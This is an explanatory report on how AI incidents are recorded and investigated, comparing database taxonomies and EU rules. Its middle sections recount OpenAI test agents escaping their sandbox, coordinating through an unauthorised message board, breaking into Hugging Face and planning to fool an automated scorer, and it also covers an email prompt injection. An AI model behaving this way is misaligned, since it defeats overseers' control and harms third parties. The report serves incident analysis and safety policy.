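CSET's scheme focuses on harm. Annotators record whether someone suffered a harm that "can be directly linked" to the behaviour of an AI system, and whether that harm was tangible, such as an injury or financial loss, or intangible, such as a violation of rights. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and other fields cover the sector and how closely a person was supervising the system, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. In 2024 the scheme covered 214 incidents. An annotator could record that the travel agency's assistant acted without supervision and harmed the agency's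 customers, but would not have to find out why it followed the instructions in the email.

The OECD's common reporting framework, which Bieringer's group criticised for leaving out the attacker, has 29 criteria and also starts from harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD intends the framework as a global benchmark. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) finds that the OECD's monitor records harm, severity, the people affected and the place, but has no explicit field for how an AI agent failed.

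MIT's "causal" scheme sounds closer to what an investigator would need. It classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after the system's release. The travel agency's theft would probably be classified as human, intentional and after release. A scam that used a deepfake of the agency's director would be classified the same way, though only the theft involved a model that followed a stranger's instructions.

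Sidhu and colleagues write that none of the schemes hosted by the AI Incident Database covers every incident in it. But MIT runs a separate tracker, and its *Incident timeline* reports that a language model has classified them all under the causal scheme. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes an early version of this process. The model first summarised the reports and assigned the categories. In a separate step, it rated the severity of the harm without seeing the reports' commentary, which had contributed to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of the severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points.

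About half of the incidents in the tracker are labeled "intentional", and only 2% happened before release, according to MIT's *Incident overview*. The most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. MIT also reports that the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. But the number of incidents involving generated images, voices and video rose sharply over a similar period, which would lower that share even if models failed as often as before.

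*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) similarly attributes most of the 499 incidents it examined to how people used the systems. Both findings are evidence against the idea that hidden model faults cause most AI incidents. They are weaker evidence of how common such faults are, because a journalist can recognise a deepfake much more easily than a model's tendency to follow hidden text.

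| Scheme | Incidents covered in the AI Incident Database | Possible entry for the travel agency's theft |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | 188 in 2024 | Transformer (potential); unsafe exposure or access (known) |
| CSET | 214 in 2024 | Harm to customers; no human supervision at the time |
| MIT causal scheme | All, labelled by a language model | Human; intentional; after release |

### Luda and the limits of news reports

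Ezell and colleagues use Luda, a South Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, to show how much an investigator can learn from public information. The AI Incident Database attributes the remarks to distributional bias. The label is reasonable, since a chatbot that learned from prejudiced conversations might well repeat the prejudice.

But the label covers several possible causes. Many developers train chatbots partly on feedback from people who rate the answers. Ezell and colleagues suggest that fuller information might reveal whether the instructions to these raters had led to biased feedback. If so, the developer could rewrite the instructions, whereas a fault in the original training text would require different data. Luda appeared in 2020, before this kind of training was common in chatbots, so the suggestion works better as an example of what the label can hide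 than as an explanation of Luda's case.

An annotator with only news reports can't choose between these causes. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that newspapers and technology sites were the main sources for the AI Incident Database in May 2024, led by *The Guardian* with 143 reports. Four named people had submitted about half of all incidents. Agarwal and Nene also compared the database with AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. The two shared only six fields: identifier, title, description, date, developer and deployer. Matching them on those fields could show that both listed Luda, but not that they agreed on the cause.

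Companies could fill some of the gaps but rarely do. The AI Incident Database lets organisations involved in an incident publish a response, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found responses for only 5.8% of the incidents added since it introduced this option. The paper also found no incidents with speculative labels from experts, which were also meant to make up for missing facts. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 incidents, found few or no cases involving processes known only inside companies and governments, and attributed this to low disclosure.

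News coverage also determines which incidents get an entry. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. A leak of 6,000 records from a small travel agency might never make the news. If it did, the article would probably name the agency and perhaps the assistant, but not the model.

Better disclosure would not provide every missing fact. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that are unavailable to the person writing the entry from facts that are unattainable for anyone. Training data is unavailable, for example, if the developer keeps it private. If nobody kept the logs, or an attacker destroyed them, no reporting duty can supply them. It may also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system.

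### A chain of causes for AI agents

Ezell and colleagues wanted a framework that would tell investigators what to look for, and modelled it on one used for aviation accidents. Its three kinds of factor, introduced earlier, divide further:

- System factors include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer gives the model) and the ordinary code around the model.
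- Contextual factors include the task, the tools available to the agent and the information it receives.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry that action out.

The last group could separate cases that look alike in a database. Paeth and colleagues mention accidents in which a car brakes unexpectedly and accidents in which the same model misreads a stop sign. A scheme based on harm might record both as collisions with similar injuries. Ezell and colleagues would also record what the car failed to detect or understand, and that might lead engineers to a different part of the software in each case.

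The system factors are useful because they cover causes outside the model. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt, which a company can correct without retraining the model. Without that disclosure, outsiders could not have assigned this cause and could easily have suspected the training data.

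For each factor, Ezell and colleagues list the evidence that would help test it, but caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. They tried the framework on EchoLeak using only public information. Without Microsoft's logs, they had to leave the system factors incomplete, so having a better list of causes didn't help them much.

*The Agent Incident Registry* proposes a database with required fields describing how an agent failed. This would make entries easier to compare, but an editor working from a newspaper article would often have to leave those fields blank or guess.

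### A security form and its coders

Bieringer and colleagues built their taxonomy for security incidents only. They interviewed twelve specialists about what a report should contain, then tested drafts on real cases. In late 2025 the taxonomy became the basis for a standard on reporting AI security incidents at ETSI, a European standards body.

It describes vulnerabilities and incidents separately and links them, which is its most useful feature for finding shared causes. If ten travel agencies lost data through the same vulnerability, each theft would have its own record, but all ten records could point to one description of the vulnerability. That description would include the exact model version, the intended use, the attack, and where the data, weights and code came from. Each incident record would add the access rights, the defences that had failed and the harm.

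The taxonomy also covers whether the incident could affect other AI systems. An answer from each reporter would give an authority a starting point for finding out whether one fault is recurring in many places.

Three of the taxonomy's designers tested it by independently tagging the same five incidents. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags that coders share by the number of different tags they used in total. Scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. Two coders who each chose six tags and agreed on five would score 5 divided by 7, or about 0.71.

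This is encouraging, but five incidents are very few, and people who had helped design the form probably agreed more than a travel agency and its vendor would. The coders disagreed most about the type of harm, where two of them had much less experience than the third. They also disagreed about whether incidents would generalise to other systems. Bieringer and colleagues say there is no standard way to judge this yet, so the answers most useful for finding a shared fault may be among the least reliable.

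ChatGPT did worse; its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55. Bieringer and colleagues recommend using language models only to assist people. MIT says that the model in its own tracker agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. These results need not conflict, since choosing between "human" and "AI" is much easier than proposing tags for an attack. A newer model would probably do better on the security form too, but it couldn't extract a model version from reports that don't contain one.

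People testing the form can also choose incidents with enough information to fill it in. People who gave early feedback called the taxonomy bureaucratic and said reporters didn't know some of the requested facts or wouldn't want to share them outside their company. Bieringer and colleagues reply that some users may need only part of it, but it is still undecided which fields should be mandatory. If the model version became optional, many reports would probably omit it. The taxonomy also doesn't yet cover AI agents, so it couldn't properly describe the travel agency's assistant without the extension that Bieringer and colleagues are working on.

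### What the Commission asks developers

The European Commission's templates could avoid the main problem with the public databases, because companies with inside knowledge have to complete the templates. The Commission's draft form for high-risk systems has open questions, which a company could answer with a good explanation or with the single word "misconfiguration". A provider that bought its model from another company might not know any more than that.

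The rules for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models go further. These developers report under a voluntary code of practice, for which the Commission has a separate template. Under the code's third draft, from 2025, which Ezell and colleagues quote, developers were to report the chain of events and a "root cause analysis". As far as possible, the analysis was to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them. Luda's developer would have had to say what in the training or the instructions made the offensive remarks likely, so "distributional bias" would hardly have been enough.

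Ezell and colleagues point out that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis or what evidence to use. One developer might run hundreds of tests on different versions of its model, while another might send a paragraph of speculation. Marking each cause as known or potential would help here too, because it would show the AI Office which causes the developer had tested.

The evidence needed to identify a cause may also be missing. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but doesn't specify fields for an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the tasks it hands to other agents. An attacker who slowly planted false notes in an agent's memory might go unnoticed for more than six months.

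The Act's reporting triggers are narrow, so the Commission could also end up with good explanations of a few severe incidents, while the public databases have poor explanations of many more.

### Evidence of hidden patterns

The early taxonomies show that many incidents look alike, but they are weak evidence that recurring model faults are hidden in incident records. Paeth and colleagues proposed a category of "variants" for incidents with the same system, similar harms and the same causes. They also found that reports of accidents involving the same vehicles often lacked the technical details to distinguish one accident from another. Sixty-eight incidents labelled "generalization failure" could come from one fault in a widely used model or from 68 unrelated faults.

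The databases therefore share much of the weakness they were meant to fix. GMF supplies the missing cause field, and its marks record uncertainty better than any official form does, but most of its annotators' information still comes from outside the company that built the model. Adding more categories won't change that. The ETSI standard and the Commission's templates have a better chance of capturing the cause because they can draw on developers and vendors directly, but neither has yet produced a public body of reports from which to judge the answers.

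Researchers could test how reliable the existing labels are by using incidents whose causes later became public, such as those involving Grok's system prompt or Waymo's trouble with chains and gates. Annotators who didn't know those causes would label each incident from the first news reports alone. If the causes they marked as known were usually right, the databases would be a better guide to shared faults than they now appear.

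## One breach, several records: Hugging Face, July 2026

Some researchers think the main thing missing is investigation, because people can't report a cause that nobody has found, even on a better form. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued for more investigation in July 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their developers or users. It also wants independent researchers to lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

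The break-in is a good test of this view because several organisations recorded it for different readers. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, in an environment without direct internet access. The agents got out by exploiting flaws in software that OpenAI ran there. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and copied some private data and code.

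### An unknown attacker

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an intruder got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers. The intruder then stole credentials and moved into other systems over a weekend. Hugging Face called the intruder an "autonomous AI agent system" but didn't know which language model it used. The company suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or a freely downloadable one without restrictions.

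No human had ordered the attack, but both suggestions imply that someone directed the agents to attack Hugging Face. On the draft EU breach form, the company could reasonably have chosen "external malicious" as the cause, and an analyst would then have counted the event among attacks by people who use AI as a tool.

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and used AI to reconstruct the attack from it in hours. But the log couldn't show whose agents had carried out the attack or what task they had been given. Even OpenAI did not recognise its own agents from the disclosure. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

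Two days later a security alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents' activity. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the outside service. These details connected the two cases. If Hugging Face's form had asked about the model, the answer would have been "unknown" and would not have connected them.

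On 21 July, five days after the first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and on "an even more capable pre-release model". It said the agents had been trying to steal the solutions to their test. The public now knew which company's models were involved and had a first account of the motive, but still had no explanation of why the models would go so far. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for details, including how the model had justified its behaviour to itself.

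Two other records contain less about the cause. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the breach to the AI system's "malfunction or misuse". This wording doesn't distinguish between two very different problems, a fault for the developer to fix and an attacker to stop. The entry names no developer or model and seems to be based on the first news reports.

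The other is a CVE number, CVE-2026-66384, for a flaw in Artifactory, the program that OpenAI used to supply its agents with software packages. The agents exploited this flaw against OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's. The number helps other Artifactory users check whether they need an update, and they need the same update whoever discovered the flaw.

### An outage and a security incident

OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

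On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory took it offline. While restoring it, responders found that someone had gained administrator access and opened a security incident. They rebuilt Artifactory, removed the credentials that agents had been sharing, and reported a flaw to its maker. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to leave messages, and within a week they had broken into Hugging Face.

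The existing categories do seem to have hidden a model-level cause here, inside a company that had all the evidence. The responders competently fixed an outage and a security hole, but neither fix changed the models' tendency to look for ways around their restrictions. OpenAI's incident-response managers didn't realise at the time what the message board meant. OpenAI has since concluded that such behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories".

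But a new category might not have been enough, because the responders on 27 June had already traced the activity to the right test and knew about the message board. They needed a rule for when to stop a run, and someone with the authority to apply it. OpenAI now plans to write such rules, which will cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

### Forty-one days to an explanation

According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face published a 23-page report, with contributions from OpenAI, on the attack in late July. On 5 August OpenAI described the agents' message board at Black Hat, a security conference. OpenAI published its full explanation of the models' behaviour on 26 August, 41 days after Hugging Face's first disclosure and 46 days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI released its technical report and a summary, while METR published a separate investigation it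 had carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns that contributed to the agents' behaviour:

- They cheated on their tasks to earn a reward, a habit known as reward hacking.
- They kept working on tasks that seemed impossible.
- They communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised.
- They adopted goals from one another.

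Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898). Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training, using AI monitors to search the models' written reasoning. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Some of these attempts had worked and earned a reward, which would make the model more likely to try again. OpenAI thinks the message boards came from another part of training, in which it rewarded agents for cooperating through an approved tool.

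This is the kind of model-level explanation that breach notices and CVE records lack, but OpenAI has not proved it and says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed". The rates come from monitors that OpenAI tuned, with hindsight, to find this behaviour. A stronger test would be to train a similar model without the rewarded examples and see whether it still attacked other systems. An annotator at the AI Incident Database would probably mark the reinforced cheating as a potential cause rather than a known one.

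OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities, and this also contributed to the breach. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI could have made a fair case for blaming missing controls, as Amazon did after the Kiro outage, but it reported both kinds of cause.

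### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses the agents' messages and written reasoning to examine what they did and why. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

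The investigation also corrected the account of the agents' motive. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains in a short summary that the agents needed only about four hours to find a way to generate the answer to any task. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

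This correction affects which remedy would work. If the agents had only wanted solutions, keeping the solutions off the internet might have removed the reason for the attack. That step would have made little difference to agents that already had the answers and were trying to disguise how they got them. OpenAI's reports still describe the search for solutions as a main driver, although its summary also mentions the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer.

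Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The investigators could not have read these by hand in that time, so they relied on AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free.

The investigators had planned to stay for only two days. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI shared a much larger set covering agents that had used the message board, and METR substantially expanded and revised its findings. Even with OpenAI cooperating, an investigation based on the first selection would have been less complete.

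The table compares the main public records at the five points where a model-level cause can drop out.

| Record | Trigger | Form | Knowledge | Coding | Joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | Break-in to its own systems | Free text, with room for the model | Model and purpose unknown | Appears to be a deliberate attack | No developer named |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Discovery that its agents were responsible | Free text | Models known; motive later revised | Cyber incident during a test | Names Hugging Face and GPT-5.6 Sol |
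| OECD entry | News coverage | Fields for harm, industry and task | Limited to news reports | "Malfunction or misuse" | No developer or model named |
| OpenAI, 26 August | Its own promise to publish a review | Free text, with a section on the models' behaviour | Training records and logs | Misaligned behaviour, including reward hacking | Main model has no public name |
| METR, 26 August | Agreement with OpenAI | Seven agreed questions | Transcripts and interviews; training out of scope | Agents' actions and aims | Uses another label for the main model |

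Even someone who had all five records would have trouble with the model names in the last column. OpenAI first called the main model a "pre-release model", then an "internal-only research prototype", and finally "Internal Model 1" in its August summary. METR used "highly-persistent internal model", a term it got from OpenAI. A reader can work out that these are the same model, but a search for any one name would miss most of the records.

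### What remained unknown

METR's investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the break-in. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it ruled out the most direct test, which was to give the model similar tasks many times and count how often it broke the rules.

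The seven questions OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the agents' later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR said the redactions, apart from those it noted, left out nothing important to its conclusions.

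The evidence also had gaps. METR estimates it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries that agents had created to test ways of fooling the scorer. The false entries METR found were all small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. Much of the analysis also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught it making mistakes and describing other agents' conduct too charitably, and wasn't confident it would have noticed deliberate deception.

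Some simpler facts are missing too. METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR reported only that the agents were told to use one specified flaw in the target program and warned that other methods would fail.

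This investigation was partial by the standard of METR's own proposal. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In August, the investigators received nearly complete transcripts and interviewed staff. METR also recommends retraining models without parts of the data to see what changes, and accepts that a full investigation could take months.

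### Whether anyone had to report it

The three American state laws on frontier AI arguably did not apply. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which left only the clause on deceiving the developer. Arnold and Llerena examined that clause's conditions in July. One condition is that the event happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. They thought the attack arguably met it, because ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking of assigned programs, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was that the event show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since any improvement in a model's abilities could be said to raise that risk.

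In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and the August investigation only partly settled the question. At least 20% of the agents in METR's data showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but in the cases METR saw, their reasoning was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. A lawyer could argue that deceiving OpenAI's scorer amounts to deceiving OpenAI, or that it doesn't, because a scorer only marks answers and is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. According to GovAI, California officials said the incident did not reach the state's reporting threshold.

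OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, although similar ones in future may not be. The EU's voluntary code of practice is closer to what an investigator would want because it includes a root cause analysis. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the code, a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

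That timetable suits this case fairly well. OpenAI could name the models within a day of connecting its agents to the break-in, but took another five weeks to publish an explanation. With a single deadline, the report would either have come too early to include the cause or have delayed the models' names.

By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, in which case OpenAI may not have had to notify anyone. In early December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

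### Investigators still need reports

Ordinary security work gave Hugging Face's users most of what they needed, and it didn't require knowing why the models had attacked. The company shut the agents out on 13 July, a week before anyone knew whose they were, and its disclosure told users to replace their access tokens. When OpenAI found the stolen credentials, the disclosure also let both companies quickly see that they were probably investigating the same incident.

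However, Hugging Face could not have reported the cause in any disclosure, because OpenAI had the evidence. This supports METR's view and is a problem for any plan that relies on the victim to fill in a better form. Similarly, the travel agency could ask its vendor for the model's name, but only the developer could investigate why the model followed instructions in a stranger's email.

The August investigation also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR acknowledges that it knew it might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. It recommends making one compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and specifying which data developers must keep. A legal duty would let investigators choose their own dates and questions, though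 a company forced to let them in might be less forthcoming than OpenAI was.

Cost is less of an obstacle for the largest incidents. In May, METR published a review of 44 incidents in which agents at major AI companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Analysing all of them at $400,000 of computing each would cost about $17.6 million, and most would presumably need much less than this one. The supply of qualified investigators may limit this work more than cost does.

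Nobody could send such a team to every firm that loses 6,000 records, so someone has to decide which cases deserve one. A short report naming the model and what it did would help with that decision, especially if many small cases involved the same model. OpenAI's experience in June and July is also a reason not to rely on investigation alone. Its responders had found the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and a category with a clear instruction to stop the run might have prevented the break-in.

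## Whether a pattern would show if the records were joined

Investigators can identify cases that share a cause only if the records contain details they can match. Simple arithmetic shows how much easier a recurring fault would be to see if reports named the model instead of only a broad category.

### How much a category leaves unknown

Suppose an authority files some reports under "software error", and four causes are equally common among them: a coding bug, a wrong setting, a faulty update and a model-level cause. Someone who knows only the category would need two well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find the cause, which is two bits of uncertainty in information theory. If the form included one question that split the four causes evenly, one bit would remain.

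The general measure is called conditional entropy. With C for the cause and K for the category, it is:

$$H(C \mid K) = -\sum_{k} p(k) \sum_{c} p(c \mid k)\,\log_2 p(c \mid k)$$

Here p(k) is the share of all reports in category k, and p(c | k) is the share of that category's reports with cause c. In the example, each cause has a share of a quarter, and the base-2 logarithm of a quarter is −2, so the result is 2 bits.

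A question that separated only the model-level cause from the other three would leave about 1.2 bits of uncertainty, because it would identify the cause in a quarter of cases and leave three possible causes in the rest. The question that splits the causes evenly would leave one bit, but 1.5 bits if half the reporters answered "don't know".

A serious weakness of the measure is that rare causes barely affect it. Imagine 100 breach notices filed under "malicious email". In 90 an employee gave away a password, in five an attachment installed malware, and in five an AI assistant obeyed hidden text, as the travel agency's did. Only 0.57 bits of uncertainty about the cause remain, so the category looks informative, yet it hides all five AI cases. An authority that used this measure should therefore also publish the share of known AI-involved failures that a search of its records would find.

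### Ten extra reports in a month

In another invented example, a flaw in one model causes ten extra reports in a month: four breach notices, three cyber incident reports and three outage reports. Each regime normally receives 100 reports a month in the relevant category. If reports arrive independently, the standard deviation of each regime's monthly total (a measure of how much it normally varies) is the square root of the average, or 10. The three regimes together normally receive two reports a month that name this model.

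| What the authority counts | Normal number | Standard deviation | Extra reports | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regime's category | 100 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 |
| All three categories together | 300 | 17.3 | 10 | 0.6 |
| One regime's reports naming the model | 0.67 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.9 |
| All three regimes' reports naming the model | 2 | 1.4 | 10 | 7.1 |

Nobody would notice 104 reports where 100 were normal. Combining the three categories hardly helps, because it adds ordinary reports as well as extra ones. Including the model's name in each report would make the extra ones noticeable, even within a single reporting regime.

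Joining the regimes' records would still make false alarms much rarer. Suppose an authority watched 50 models like this one and investigated whenever a single regime received five reports naming the same model. Chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every ten months. If the authority pooled the reports from all the regimes and waited for 12 naming the same model, chance would trigger one less than once in a thousand years.

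The example depends heavily on the model being rarely reported. A very popular model might normally appear in 50 reports a month, and ten more would be an excess of only 1.4 standard deviations. Asking what the AI system did would help. If only two of the 50 reports normally involved an assistant sending data to a stranger, and all ten extra reports did, the excess would again be 7.1 standard deviations.

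Missing answers would weaken the signal, but less than proportionally. If only a quarter of reporters named the model, the excess would fall by half, to about 3.5, because the normal number of reports would shrink too. This assumes that reporters leave the name out at random. The loss would be greater if the companies with the worst failures were the most likely to leave it out.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse matched the Canvas filings by vendor, and NHTSA grouped the Waymo crashes by driving system. Both are evidence that identifiers can link related records. But in each case one company's name was enough to link them, and it wouldn't be for a language model used in ten vendors' products.

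### One event, several reports

Pooled records also need event numbers, because one failure can produce several reports. The ten extra reports might come from only four thefts, if all four led to breach notices and three also each led to a cyber report and an outage report. An authority that counted reports would then overstate the problem. If ordinary events also produced two or three reports each, a count of events would show an excess of about 4.5 standard deviations, which is still a clear signal but weaker than 7.1.

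The travel agency could number its breach notice and give that number to the vendor, which would copy it into the outage report. They could connect the CVE record using the kind of link between incidents and vulnerabilities in Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy, which also allows for a theft that involves several flaws. Someone would have to assign the identifiers and review the labels, and Bieringer and colleagues suggest a body similar to the organisations that issue CVE numbers.

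Few of today's records have such links. Of the nine collections of AI incidents and flaws that Bieringer and colleagues compared in July 2026, four link to CVE: Huntr, the AI Risk Database, AVID and MITRE's case studies. The two best-known incident databases, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, do not. Seven of the nine offer machine-readable data for researchers to download, so the technical obstacles seem modest. But a CVE number identifies a flaw in a product, so these links wouldn't connect two products that run on the same model.

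### What banks must do about repeated incidents

DORA, the EU law on financial firms' computer systems, has a rule for incidents that seem minor individually. Under Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, which sets out the details, a firm must treat recurring incidents as one major incident if they have happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms must check for such groups every month, though the rule exempts the smallest firms.

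If a bank's AI agent deleted a few payment files in March and again in May, each event might not be reportable on its own. The bank would have to check whether they had the same cause. If they did, and the combined damage was large enough, it would have to report them together.

Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Gomez and colleagues, which found that neither California's SB 53 nor the EU AI Act has a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. DORA has such a rule, and copying it into both laws would be a clear improvement, particularly for developers, who can see failures across many customers.

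It would do less for the companies that use the models. Each bank looks only at its own incidents. If the same agent deleted files once at each of ten banks, no bank would have a recurring incident to report, although the agent's developer would have ten incidents.

### Europe's plan for a single reporting point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. It would bring some incident reports together through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, gives the principle as "report once, share many".

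The plan did not include AI Act reports. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes a single mechanism for cybersecurity incidents and puts the changes to the AI Act in a separate proposal. *Regulatory Simplification*, by the telecoms company Telefónica, lists AI incident reporting as "not yet included". In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (February 2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks lawmakers for one entry point that covers the AI Act as well as the cyber and data laws, with one harmonised template.

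Member states then changed the plan. Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands agreed a shared position on the entry point, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), a collection of governments' comments. By May the Council, which represents the member states, was working on a version with a separate entry point in each country. The Council of the EU's *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026* (2026) again omits the AI Act from the laws whose reports would go through these national points. It lists five: NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the rules on electronic identification, and the directive on critical entities.

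Under the May draft, a company would send one notification that reached every relevant authority in its country. That would solve part of the problem of event numbers, because the data protection and cyber authorities would read the same document, but the travel agency and its vendor would still file separately.

The draft does much less to join records across borders. ENISA would run a website to direct companies to the right national entry point, but the website could not receive or store notifications. Governments would choose which information to share. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note on the next draft in June, confirms that they would keep control over the information and access to it. Governments would only have to "endeavour" to make their systems work together.

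The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position keeps the national entry points and rejects the EU-level one, but seeks a more harmonised framework for notifications. Talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The single EU entry point could therefore still return, and Parliament could ask to include AI reports.

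National entry points fit each country's laws and authorities, and they avoid creating a single store of every company's security failures, which would be valuable to a thief. But they are a poor way to find a fault in a model used across Europe. If the ten extra reports and the two ordinary ones were spread evenly over five countries, the excess in each country would be about 3.2 standard deviations instead of 7.1.

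The June draft would also reduce the number of breach notices. Organisations would have to notify their authority only if a breach was likely to cause a *high* risk to people's rights, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72. This would spare authorities many trivial notices. But someone looking for a pattern needs to see small leaks with a common cause, and under the new threshold many of them would stay in companies' own files.

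The May draft would require a review of the common EU breach form at least every three years, to take account of new security threats. A question about the AI system could be added during a review without a new law.

### Secrets, and companies that don't know their model

The most practical obstacle is that a company using an AI product often can't say which model the product runs on. The travel agency knows the name of its assistant and the time of the leak. If the vendor keeps a dated record of the models it has used, those two details may be enough for the vendor or an authority to look up the version. An automatic product code in the assistant's settings would make the lookup easier.

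Some products send simple requests to one model and difficult ones to another, so a date alone would not identify the model involved. The vendor would have to record which model handled each request. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy does not yet cover systems with more than one model. A developer may also change a model without renaming it, and only the developer can supply the date of the change.

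Vendors may know which model a product uses but want to keep it secret. Rivals could learn this from a public report, or work out that the vendor has switched to a cheaper model. When Bieringer and colleagues asked specialists what they wanted from a reporting scheme, one request was that it properly treat the model as its owner's intellectual property.

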